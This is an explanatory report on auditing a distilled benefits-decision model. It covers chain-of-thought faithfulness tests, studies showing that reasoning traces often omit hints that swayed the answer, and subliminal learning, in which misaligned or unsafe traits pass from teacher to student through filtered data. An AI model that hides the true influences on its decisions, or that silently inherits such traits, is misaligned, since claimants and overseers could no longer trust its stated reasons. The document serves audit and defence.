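The test of 2,000 claims measures how often the model decides correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model decided for the reasons in its trace.

A trace is correct if its steps are true and follow from the rules and the letter. It resembles the teacher's if the teacher might well have written it. It is faithful if it reflects what determined the student's answer. A trace can have some of these properties without the others. Here are three invented cases for the claimant who worked 78 hours over five weeks:

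| What the trace contains | What determined the decision | Correct | Like the teacher's | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 78 by 5, compares 15.6 with 16, approves | That calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same text | The claimant's postcode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts three weeks under 16 hours, approves | That count | No | No | Yes |

Distillation directly trains the student only to resemble the teacher, and the office's verifier helps with correctness. But no part of the training compares the trace with the computation behind the student's decision, so even a perfectly faithful teacher could produce an unfaithful student. For example, if the teacher reaches "qualifies" by doing the division, the student may learn to write the same division but base its decision on a phrase in the letter such as "only a few shifts".

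*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a way to estimate whether each step in a distilled model's trace more likely comes from the teacher or from the student's behavior before distillation. An auditor could use this to find out where a tendency to skip exceptions began, but a sentence learned from the teacher may still have no effect on the decision.

### Five tests

Nobody can tell whether a trace is faithful just by reading it, so researchers change something and check whether the decision changes as it should. The auditor can run all these tests on the office's own file.

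| Test | Procedure | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a note recommending a decision, then read the traces of claims that switch to it | The trace doesn't give the note as a reason | Covers only hints the tester thinks of |
| Early answer | Make the model decide with no trace, or with only part of one | The decision is the same as with the full trace | Easy claims may not need a trace |
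| Inserted mistake | Change the total from 78 to 88, delete the rest of the trace and let the model continue | The decision stays the same | The model may correct the mistake |
| Paraphrase | Reword the trace without changing its meaning, then let the model decide | The decision changes | Rewording may alter the meaning slightly |
| Changed or deleted evidence | Change the hours in the letter so that a different decision is right, or remove them | The old decision remains, or the model doesn't ask for the missing hours | Tests the use of the letter, not the honesty of the trace |

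*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) applied the early-answer test to four large models on 100 GSM8K problems. Each model solved a problem step by step and then, separately, gave only the final number. Mehta counted a trace as faithful if the two answers differed. With one trace per problem, GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.27. A low score may only mean that a model could solve these grade-school problems with or without written reasoning. As Mehta acknowledges, the test measures whether the reasoning was necessary, and a model can use reasoning that it didn't need.

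Claude's score rose to 0.89 when Mehta sampled five traces per problem. These traces came from the same model with the same settings, so the average score should hardly have changed. An error in extracting the answers seems a likelier cause than better reasoning. The office votes over five attempts, but it shouldn't assume from this result that voting makes the traces more faithful.

### A hint test with a control for chance

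Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a colleague's opinion sways the model. She takes 900 claims that the model correctly approved and runs each one twice more. One version includes the note "The officer who opened this letter thinks it should be refused." The other has a neutral note of similar length, "The officer who opened this letter works on the second floor." These results are invented:

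| Added note | Still approved | Switched to refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 873 | 27 (3%) |
| Recommends refusal | 792 | 108 (12%) |

The neutral note gives no reason to refuse anyone, so its 27 switches come from random sampling and the small effect of adding any text. About 27 of the 108 switches in the version with the recommendation probably have the same causes, which leaves about 81 due to the recommendation.

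The auditor then reads the 108 traces and finds that 60 give the officer's opinion as a reason. Without the control, she would calculate that the model discloses the hint in 60/108, or 56%, of cases. If none of the chance switches cites the opinion, the better estimate is

60 / (108 − 27) ≈ 74%

About 21 of the 48 claimants were therefore refused because of an opinion that doesn't appear in their traces. To find out which ones, she can run each of the 48 claims another 20 times with each note. If the model refuses a claim once with the neutral note and 15 times with the recommendation, the recommendation almost certainly caused the refusal.

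*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) includes a similar control. Adding "Please answer this question:" to the prompt changed between 1.3% and 4.0% of three reasoning models' answers. Seven actual cues changed between 2.2% and 30.9% of answers from one of these models, a version of Gemini. That model's chance rate was 1.4%, so most of the switches under the weakest cue may have had nothing to do with the cue. The problem is greater for the benefits office than for a test with four possible answers, because when there are only two decisions, every chance switch is to the one the hint recommends.

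### How often open models disclose a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports hint tests on 12 open-weights reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with written hints pointing to a wrong answer. They switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the trace disclosed reliance on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and had little to do with their size.

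Disclosure also varied widely with the type of hint. Models disclosed 79% of switches when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it was presented as a professor's opinion and 36% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. The last type is the most worrying for the office, because a renewal claim may well arrive with last year's decision attached.

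Young also judged the same traces with a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage of switches that each method counted as disclosed.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
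| All 12 models | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The office's teacher, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is more faithful than its 7-billion-parameter relative by one method and less faithful by the other. The word search probably overstates faithfulness, since it counts any trace that mentions a professor's opinion, even if the trace then dismisses it. The wording of the hints matters too. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate at 39%, and Young partly attributes the difference to using more explicit hints. A disclosure rate therefore means little without the exact hints and judging instructions. The office should also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

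Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches are due to chance. That share is probably small for most hints, because hints changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers on average.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers 15 open-weights models, including both of these Olmo sizes, with three random seeds and three system prompts. Its main finding is that whether a model discloses a cue depends on where and how the cue reaches it. The auditor should therefore keep the office's own system prompt and put her hints where they would appear in practice, such as in the letter or a note on the file.

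Even when a model discloses a hint, it may do so only in the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the traces and final answers of 10,506 responses that followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer; in 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% in neither. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the trace-only figure was 88.3%. These numbers are rough, because the search can miss paraphrases and counts ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent". But the gap is large enough that the office should keep and review full traces, not just the short explanation after them.

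### Why depending on a trace is not the same as disclosing every influence

Distilled models seem to depend on their reasoning traces more than other models. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models with three instruction-tuned chat models and two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and the kind of analysis found in law-school admission tests. The researchers recorded each model's answer before any reasoning and again at the end. The distilled models changed their answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the models trained by reinforcement learning.

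They also measured the probability of the final answer after every step. In the chat models it usually stayed flat, as if the answer was settled before the reasoning began. In the distilled models it rose, often sharply near the end. The distilled models were also much less certain to begin with, so many of their first answers were probably close to guesses. The 65% therefore partly reflects how poorly these models answer without a reasoning trace. They still depend on the trace in that sense, which is mildly reassuring for an office that wants the trace to affect the answer.

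Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied how information moves from the trace to the answer in DeepSeek's students with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first made the models skip the trace by filling in a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. On MATH-500, the students were about 10% more accurate with a trace than without one, while the gain for DeepSeek-R1 was about 5%. The comparison may understate how much the answers depend on reasoning, because the prompt still asked for step-by-step reasoning and the models could do some of it in their answers.

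Zhang and colleagues then examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to look back at earlier tokens. While the student models generated their answers, the attention of some parts of their middle layers moved through the trace in step with the answer, often stopping at words such as "wait". Attention to a token doesn't prove that the token affected the answer, so they also altered the models' internal values at key points in the trace. In controlled examples, these changes could reverse the answer.

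A trace can determine the answer without showing what influenced the trace itself. Suppose people who left a job without good reason are ineligible for a benefit, and a claimant left to care for her father. The model writes "caring for a parent who has other help is not a good reason" and refuses the claim. If the auditor changes that sentence, the decision changes, so the trace passes the inserted-mistake test. Yet the model might have written the opposite sentence if the same letter had a different postcode, in which case the postcode influenced the decision through the trace without appearing in it.

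*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can sway the choices at individual steps while the written reasoning remains plausible. An influence on the answer can also bypass the written reasoning completely. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues rule out the simple picture in which the question determines the written reasoning and that reasoning alone determines the answer.

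Lewis-Lim and colleagues found signs that written reasoning nudged DeepSeek's 7- and 8-billion-parameter students toward their answers. When a hint changed the answer and the trace didn't mention the hint's influence, the probability of the hinted answer often still rose step by step. In the full reasoning models, that probability stayed high from the start, even when the trace did mention the influence. Testing whether the answer depends on the trace would therefore pass some traces that omit the hint's influence and fail some that include it.

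### Better answers with weaker use of the evidence

The most natural test for the office is to change the letter, because a decision should depend on the facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, found that on-policy distillation can make a student more accurate but worse at changing its answer when the facts change. They used questions about scientific papers, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model as the student and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. For each test question, they edited one fact in the paper so that a different answer became correct, and updated every other mention of that fact. They call it evidence bypass when a model that answered correctly at first keeps its old answer after the edit.

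| Training | Correct on original paper | Correct on edited paper | Evidence bypass | Declined when evidence was missing | Claims supported by the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| SFT on answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| SFT on traces with correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |
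| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

An ordinary accuracy test would rank on-policy distillation first, although it did worst in every column that depends on the evidence. SFT on traces shifted the results in the same direction by a smaller amount, so the office can't avoid the problem just by skipping on-policy distillation. Bypass rates aren't perfectly comparable across models, because each covers only the questions that model first got right. The fall in accuracy on edited papers doesn't have this limitation.

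Bypass grew most on questions where the untrained student already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. On-policy distillation added about 5 percentage points of bypass in the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest, and 20 in the quarter where it was strongest. The office's base model was probably trained on old versions of the benefit rules, so the risk of bypass is greatest just after a rule changes.

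The study's answers were at most 768 tokens long. Longer traces might make a student model read the evidence more carefully or give it more chances to depart from the evidence, so the office has to measure their effect itself. Its claim generator can produce 500 pairs of letters that differ only in the hours worked, with the average on opposite sides of the limit. If the model gives both letters in a pair the same decision, the auditor compares the traces. If the trace for the changed letter copies the original hours, it contains a visible reading error. If it copies the new hours, calculates the new average and still reaches the original decision, the failure is much more serious, because the written reasoning had no effect on the decision.

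The most effective remedy that Xu and colleagues tested was to show the teacher, but not the student, the exact passage containing the answer. Bypass fell to 14.8%, below the level of the untrained student, and accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6%. The office could do the same with little extra work, because its program can identify which figures decide each invented claim.

The paired method in the last row of the table instead trains the student on both versions of a paper and adds a penalty for each version:

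penalty = max(0, m − s(right answer) + s(other answer))

Here s is the answer's average log-probability per token, and m is a margin of 0.2. If the student reads a letter with an average of 15.6 hours and gives "qualifies" a probability of 0.5 and "refused" 0.45, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.69 − 0.80 = 0.09. It disappears once "qualifies" is about 1.2 times as probable as "refused". The penalty is essential to the method, since training on the pairs without it gave 38.5% on edited papers, no better than ordinary on-policy distillation. But the formula scores each answer as if it came straight after the document, with no reasoning in between. This could encourage a model that is supposed to reason first to decide early, so the office should try the teacher's extra passage before trying this penalty.

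### How much an incomplete trace reveals

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives the main argument for relying on traces that leave things out. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats a trace as scratch paper. If a model can't do something without writing down its steps, the trace should show signs of what it is doing, even when the model doesn't describe its motives.

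To test this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. A trace counted as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every main step of working it out. Of 21,272 responses with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, only three were plausibly unfaithful.

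A second model then read the problems and traces, without the clues, and judged whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the responses written without one. It detected about 99% even for the simplest clues, which were often missing from the traces.

These results don't transfer easily to benefit claims. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because by default Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. More importantly, the influences the office fears, such as a postcode or the word "epilepsy", are simple enough to affect a model's answer without any written steps. METR's detector probably recognised simple clues because the models couldn't solve the problems, so their traces contained no genuine solution. But a benefits model can write a complete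 and correct calculation whether or not the postcode decided the case.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning also treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI, and argues that they are wrong to do so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint tests behind such arguments treat any unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, which assumes that a neat series of sentences could capture everything a model computes. A trace might omit a hint and still describe other parts of the computation accurately.

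Much of this disagreement depends on how the reader will use the trace. Someone checking thousands of responses for misbehaviour benefits from traces that are usually informative. A refused claimant has only one trace, and it may omit the influence she would want to challenge. The office should use traces for monitoring but hold them to a stricter standard when it offers them as reasons for a decision.

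### Reasoning that moves into the parameters

Some training methods shorten the trace by teaching the model to do part of the work without writing it down. This can save most of the cost of running a reasoning model, but it leaves less to inspect. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the same model. The teacher received the question and the first part of a finished trace, while the student received only the question. Through on-policy distillation, the student learned to continue as though it had already written the part given only to the teacher.

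On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 94% with full reasoning of about 2,300 tokens, and a student trained with the whole trace hidden scored about 92% with one eighth as many. In graph colouring, a model assigns colours to connected points so that no two neighbours match. Hiding the whole trace reduced accuracy on this task to 12%, compared with 92% for the teacher, but hiding 30% to 70% of it gave higher accuracy than the teacher's with about half to two thirds of the tokens. Kalwar and colleagues note that the remaining traces "seem disconnected, as if beginning from an intermediate point in the reasoning".

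A benefits model trained this way might begin with "15.6 is below 16". A reader could recalculate the average from the letter, but if the figure were wrong, she couldn't tell whether the model had misread a week, included the wrong weeks or added incorrectly. Training on Silvestri and Cetin's truncated traces, described earlier, could have a similar effect.

A student can also learn to skip the reasoning on a narrow task without losing much accuracy on it. When the same researchers used SFT to train Qwen3-4B on graph-colouring solutions alone, it scored 88.7% on similar graphs with answers of only 68 tokens, but 11.4% on harder graphs. Deciding benefit claims is a narrow task too, and after several passes over 100,000 traces the office's student might be able to decide many claims immediately while still writing a long trace. The early-answer test can reveal this. If the student decides 95%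 of simple claims correctly without a trace but only 60% of claims with exceptions, its traces probably contribute to its answers mainly on the harder claims. The office should keep the full traces and repeat this test after each round of training.

### What a reviewer may conclude from one trace

A staff member who confirms a refusal can check whether the trace copies the right figures from the letter, applies a rule that is in force and reaches a conclusion that follows from them. If the trace passes, the reviewer may conclude that the rules justify the refusal, even if the trace is unfaithful, because the justification depends only on the rules and the facts. If the trace fails, the reviewer should decide the claim afresh, since the trace gives no valid reason for the refusal.

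The reviewer can't conclude from one trace that nothing else influenced the model. Evidence about other influences has to come from tests on many claims, such as the pairs of letters with and without epilepsy, the planted notes and the changed hours. If one of these tests finds no effect in several hundred pairs, the office can put an upper limit on how often that influence changes a decision, but it learns nothing about influences it didn't test.

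Rules that require judgement need more caution. Two reviewers can easily agree that 78 divided by 5 is 15.6, but they may find it plausible either that caring for a parent is a good reason to leave a job or that it isn't. A hidden influence can most easily change the model's answer on questions like this, and the trace is least useful for detecting it. Staff should therefore decide these questions before they read the model's reasoning, so that a fluent trace can't sway them.

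The refusal letter should state, as the office's own reasons, the figures, rule and conclusion that the reviewer confirmed. If the claimant asks for the trace, the office can attach it, labelled as text the model generated before its decision and not as a full explanation of that decision.

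## Traits that pass from teacher to student unseen

The tests of the student's reasoning cover influences that somebody thought to look for, such as a postcode or a colleague's note. A student can also pick up a trait from its teacher through traces that pass a verifier and never mention the trait. Researchers call this hidden trait transfer "subliminal learning".

### A teacher that loves owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which Nature published in April 2026. Their experiment has five steps, according to van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, who repeated part of it:

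1. The researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, by fine-tuning it or by adding a system prompt. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher produces text unrelated to the trait, such as continuations of number sequences, computer code or reasoning traces.
3. A filter removes every output that refers to the trait or has the wrong format. For number sequences, only digits and separators remain.
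4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on what is left. This student never sees the teacher's system prompt.
5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

A control student trains in the same way on outputs from the original model, which does not have the trait. If only the first student comes to prefer owls, the cause must be the teacher's trait rather than the training on numbers.

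Harmful behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), a press notice on the study, reports that students produced harmful answers after training on number sequences from a misaligned teacher (one inclined to harmful behaviour). The researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations before training.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its fine-tuning service has since closed, so other groups have to work with open models. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on number sequences from teachers with various traits. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait before and after training.

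| Teacher's trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 |
| Prefers whales | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prefers cats | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gives malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Repeated runs differed widely, with a standard deviation for owls of 16 points in Qwen and 23 in Llama. The largest effect in the tests by van der Weijden and colleagues involved politicians. A student trained on numbers from a Trump-admiring teacher mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a Qwen control student.

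### Why a shared starting point matters

The simplest version of the experiment uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) describes such a network with ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains only on the digits. The student starts from the same random parameters and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognises digits well above chance, although it has never trained on one. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the extra outputs carry information because they share their inner layers with the digit outputs.

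Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small training step on any output of the teacher can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's. The step moves them at least partly toward the teacher's parameters or, at worst, perpendicular to that direction.

Madl gives an approximation that shows why. Let Δ be the change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J record how much each output responds to a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that reduces the squared difference takes a step d proportional to JᵀJΔ, so

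Δ · d ∝ Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's parameter change, Δ, is a square, so it is never negative, whatever the training questions are about. Suppose the trait changed two parameters by 2 and 1, so Δ = (2, 1), and the output for some unrelated question changes by J = (1, −1) per unit change in each parameter. The teacher's output differs by 2 − 1 = 1, and the student's step is (1, −1). The second parameter moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the step and Δ is 1, so the step as a whole still goes toward the teacher.

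The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, because J has to describe both models. In two networks with different random initializations, the same parameter has different effects.

The theorem also covers only a single step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the direction of later steps, especially once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the direction in the digit experiment and found that it stayed weakly but consistently positive throughout training. But a student can move toward its teacher's parameters without showing the trait, as most of the Llama results suggest.

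The office's teacher and student come from separate pretraining runs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It would apply if the office updated its model after the rules changed and used the previous version as a teacher to restore the model's reasoning habits. If that version had become too strict with some claimants, the new one could inherit the strictness even if the traces were correct.

### What carries the trait

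Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the trait passes through entangled tokens. A model has many more tokens than dimensions to represent them, so raising one token's probability can also raise that of an unrelated token. If "owl" and "412" were linked, a teacher that loves owls would write 412 slightly too often, and a student that learned to write 412 would become more likely to say "owl".

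Entanglement between tokens can't be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues trained only on tokens that were not entangled, and the trait still passed to the student. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions at which teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed the effect. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) notes that a "link" between two tokens can mean at least four different things, and that evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

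Entanglement does seem to matter in some settings. Madl trained students on teachers' outputs but left the name of a favoured company or other entity out of the loss. The students' probability for the name still rose to an average of 0.40, about 2,500 times its original level. The effect almost vanished when Madl edited the output layer to separate the name from its neighbours.

Blank and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can shift a model's behaviour when added to its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads text. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote those numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the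 student. Removing the learned vector from a trained student eliminated more than half of the behaviour. Traits didn't transfer when their vectors couldn't change the original model's answers, so the theory also helps predict which traits will pass.

Liu and colleagues explain how such a weak signal builds up. For each response r to a question p, they calculate a preference gap:

G = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

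The gap G is positive on average, because the teacher wrote the responses under the trait prompt, but any single response can have a negative gap. Suppose the average gap is 0.02 and the typical random variation is 0.5. Over 100 examples, the gaps add up to about 2, with random variation of about 5, which hides the signal. Over 10,000 examples, they add up to about 200, with variation of about 50. Measurements by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. The correlation between an example's gap and its immediate effect on the student was 0.05 to 0.27. When they grouped examples by gap and trained for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85.

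These explanations are largely compatible. The divergence-token explanation describes where the signal is, the steering-vector explanation describes what the student learns from it, and the drift explanation describes how it accumulates.

### Where the effect weakens or disappears

The effect depends heavily on the model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some traits reversed. For example, Qwen students named elephants less often than the control did after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for elephants.

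The training method matters as much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the adapter, which limits how complex a change LoRA can learn. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers named wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA.

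But "artifact" is probably too strong. The students in the digit experiment don't use LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for customers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) also produced the effect in models that had seemed immune, by training only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers. So finding no effect with one training method doesn't show that the data are harmless. The office's choice of full fine-tuning for the final model lowers the risk, but by an unknown amount.

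A trait may also appear only when the student is given the prompt it was trained with. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. The office uses the same template in training and in service, so an auditor has to test with that template too.

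Most of these experiments use number sequences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho et al., 2026) also tests reasoning traces, which are closer to the office's data. Teacher models that favored a particular animal solved GSM8K problems, and a filter removed wrong answers and mentions of the animal. Averaged over five models, the students' probability of naming the animal rose by about 3 percentage points with either kind of data, but the increase varied by model. In Gemma-3-4B it was 13.3 points with reasoning traces and 2.2 with numbers, while in Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.3 points with reasoning traces and 9.1 with numbers. The office therefore can't assume that reasoning traces are safer than numbers.

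Traits can also pass through on-policy distillation, because the student learns from the teacher's scores. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) predicts that this method will align the student with the teacher mainly on behaviour the student already tends to produce. That would limit the spread of entirely new traits but could strengthen existing ones.

### Transfer between model families

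The most obvious protection is a teacher from a different model family, which works well for number sequences. In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, Qwen students gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time after training on numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher, but 0.4% and 0.0% of the time after training on numbers from malicious Llama and Gemma teachers. This happened even though Liu and colleagues had selected the examples expected to influence each student most. The earlier finding that an American student model did not inherit a Chinese teacher's censorship is consistent with this result.

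The protection isn't complete. Draganov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover many subjects. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students learned unsafe habits from records of safe tasks, even after the researchers removed telltale words. In one version, the habit was to try chmod, a command that changes file permissions, before any alternative. Liu and colleagues describe this as transfer between families.

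One plausible reason is that a trait can affect text both in ways specific to one model, such as using the number 412 slightly too often, and in ways that would influence almost any student similarly, such as a suspicious tone. Number sequences leave little room for tone, but answers to broad questions leave plenty. Although benefit claims are a single task, the letters describe illness, family and work, so a teacher's distrust of claimants could affect its wording even if all its decisions were correct. The office therefore can't rely on the difference between its two models to keep such a trait from passing to the student.

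### Why reading the data is not enough

An auditor can read every trace and still miss a trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences from a teacher with a trait from those of a control. Given one sequence of each kind, it would have picked the right one about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Madl's experiment shows that deleting every mention of a name doesn't remove the preference for it.

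Rewording the traces doesn't reliably stop traits from passing to the student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroys the signal. But when Yanagisawa and colleagues rephrased the questions in their reasoning data, the trait still passed in many cases.

Testing the student for the suspected trait is necessary but can be too narrow. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured 30 traits at a time in various settings and found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". An auditor who worries about hostility to claimants with epilepsy should therefore also test the student on letters about other illnesses.

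### Limiting the transfer during training

Yanagisawa and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the student from moving away from the original model early in training:

loss = SFT loss + λ × KL(original model, student)

In a run of three passes, the weight λ stays at 1 for the first pass and then falls steadily to zero. The method doesn't require knowing the trait. The table compares the method with ordinary SFT on reasoning traces from animal-loving teachers. Results are in percentage points gained over the untrained model.

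| Student | Trait, ordinary SFT | Trait, with penalty | GSM8K, ordinary SFT | GSM8K, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | −0.1 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | −0.1 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.3 | 4.1 | 23.9 | 25.4 |

The penalty helped in every case, but Gemma kept almost a third of the trait and Llama's mathematics score fell by 7 points. Kitkana and Arora found that the penalty failed to stop the transfer in the digit experiment. These students had already learned to follow instructions, while the office starts from a base model that has to change a great deal. Penalizing that change could keep the model from learning to reason in the office's format.

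When the trait is known, a narrower penalty can work better. Liu and colleagues penalised movement only along the direction associated with the trait, and the rate of malicious answers in Qwen fell from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. A general KL penalty that achieved the same reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points. In Llama, though, the narrow penalty led to a loss of about 4 points in the animal tests.

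### Searching for a trait nobody has named

Two newer methods look for unknown traits. One is SALVE, which Hu and colleagues based on the idea that the prompt behind a set of responses should predict them better than any other prompt. SALVE finds a list of numbers that works like such a prompt, has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from teachers with a preference for a particular animal, the recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 trials. SALVE sometimes succeeded even when the student had not acquired the trait. An auditor could use it to look for instructions that the office gave the teacher but didn't record. It was less reliable when the researchers had created the trait with a steering vector, so it may also miss traits that come from a teacher's training.

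Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, search the students' parameters for hidden traits. One teacher produces data for several tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same base model. A trait should change every copy by a similar amount, while useful skills should vary from task to task. The method therefore favours directions where the average change is large relative to its variance. Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction and by 2, 5 and 8 in another. The ratios of mean to variance are 1/0.0067 ≈ 150 and 5/6 ≈ 0.8, so the first direction is the likelier trait. The auditor can then exaggerate that change and see how the model behaves.

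This method recovered animal preferences in Qwen without labels. But it returns a direction even when no trait exists, and it assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks. Excessive suspicion of claimants is closely tied to deciding claims, so to detect it the office would need traces from the same teacher on quite different tasks.

Traits that depend on a condition may be the hardest to find. Madl studied teachers that agreed with users' false statements. The students acquired about 63% of this effect, even though the loss excluded the words that signalled agreement or correction. Four kinds of audit missed the effect in two model families. A benefits model that became stricter only when a letter mentioned a particular illness would be similar.

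### A control student for the benefits model

The office can adapt the control from the original experiment. Suppose its instructions to the teacher include the line "Claimants sometimes understate their hours", added so the teacher would check letters against payslips. The student's training data doesn't include this line, just as the student's training data in the original experiment didn't include the system prompt that made the teacher favor owls.

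For the control, the office removes the line and uses the same teacher, with weights whose hash matches that of the original download. The teacher writes new traces for the same claims, and the same verifier checks them. The office trains only on claims that passed in both sets, so both groups of students see the same claims and correct decisions, and only the reasoning text differs. The office has to use the same training method as for the final model, because a LoRA trial could show a trait that full fine-tuning doesn't, or the reverse.

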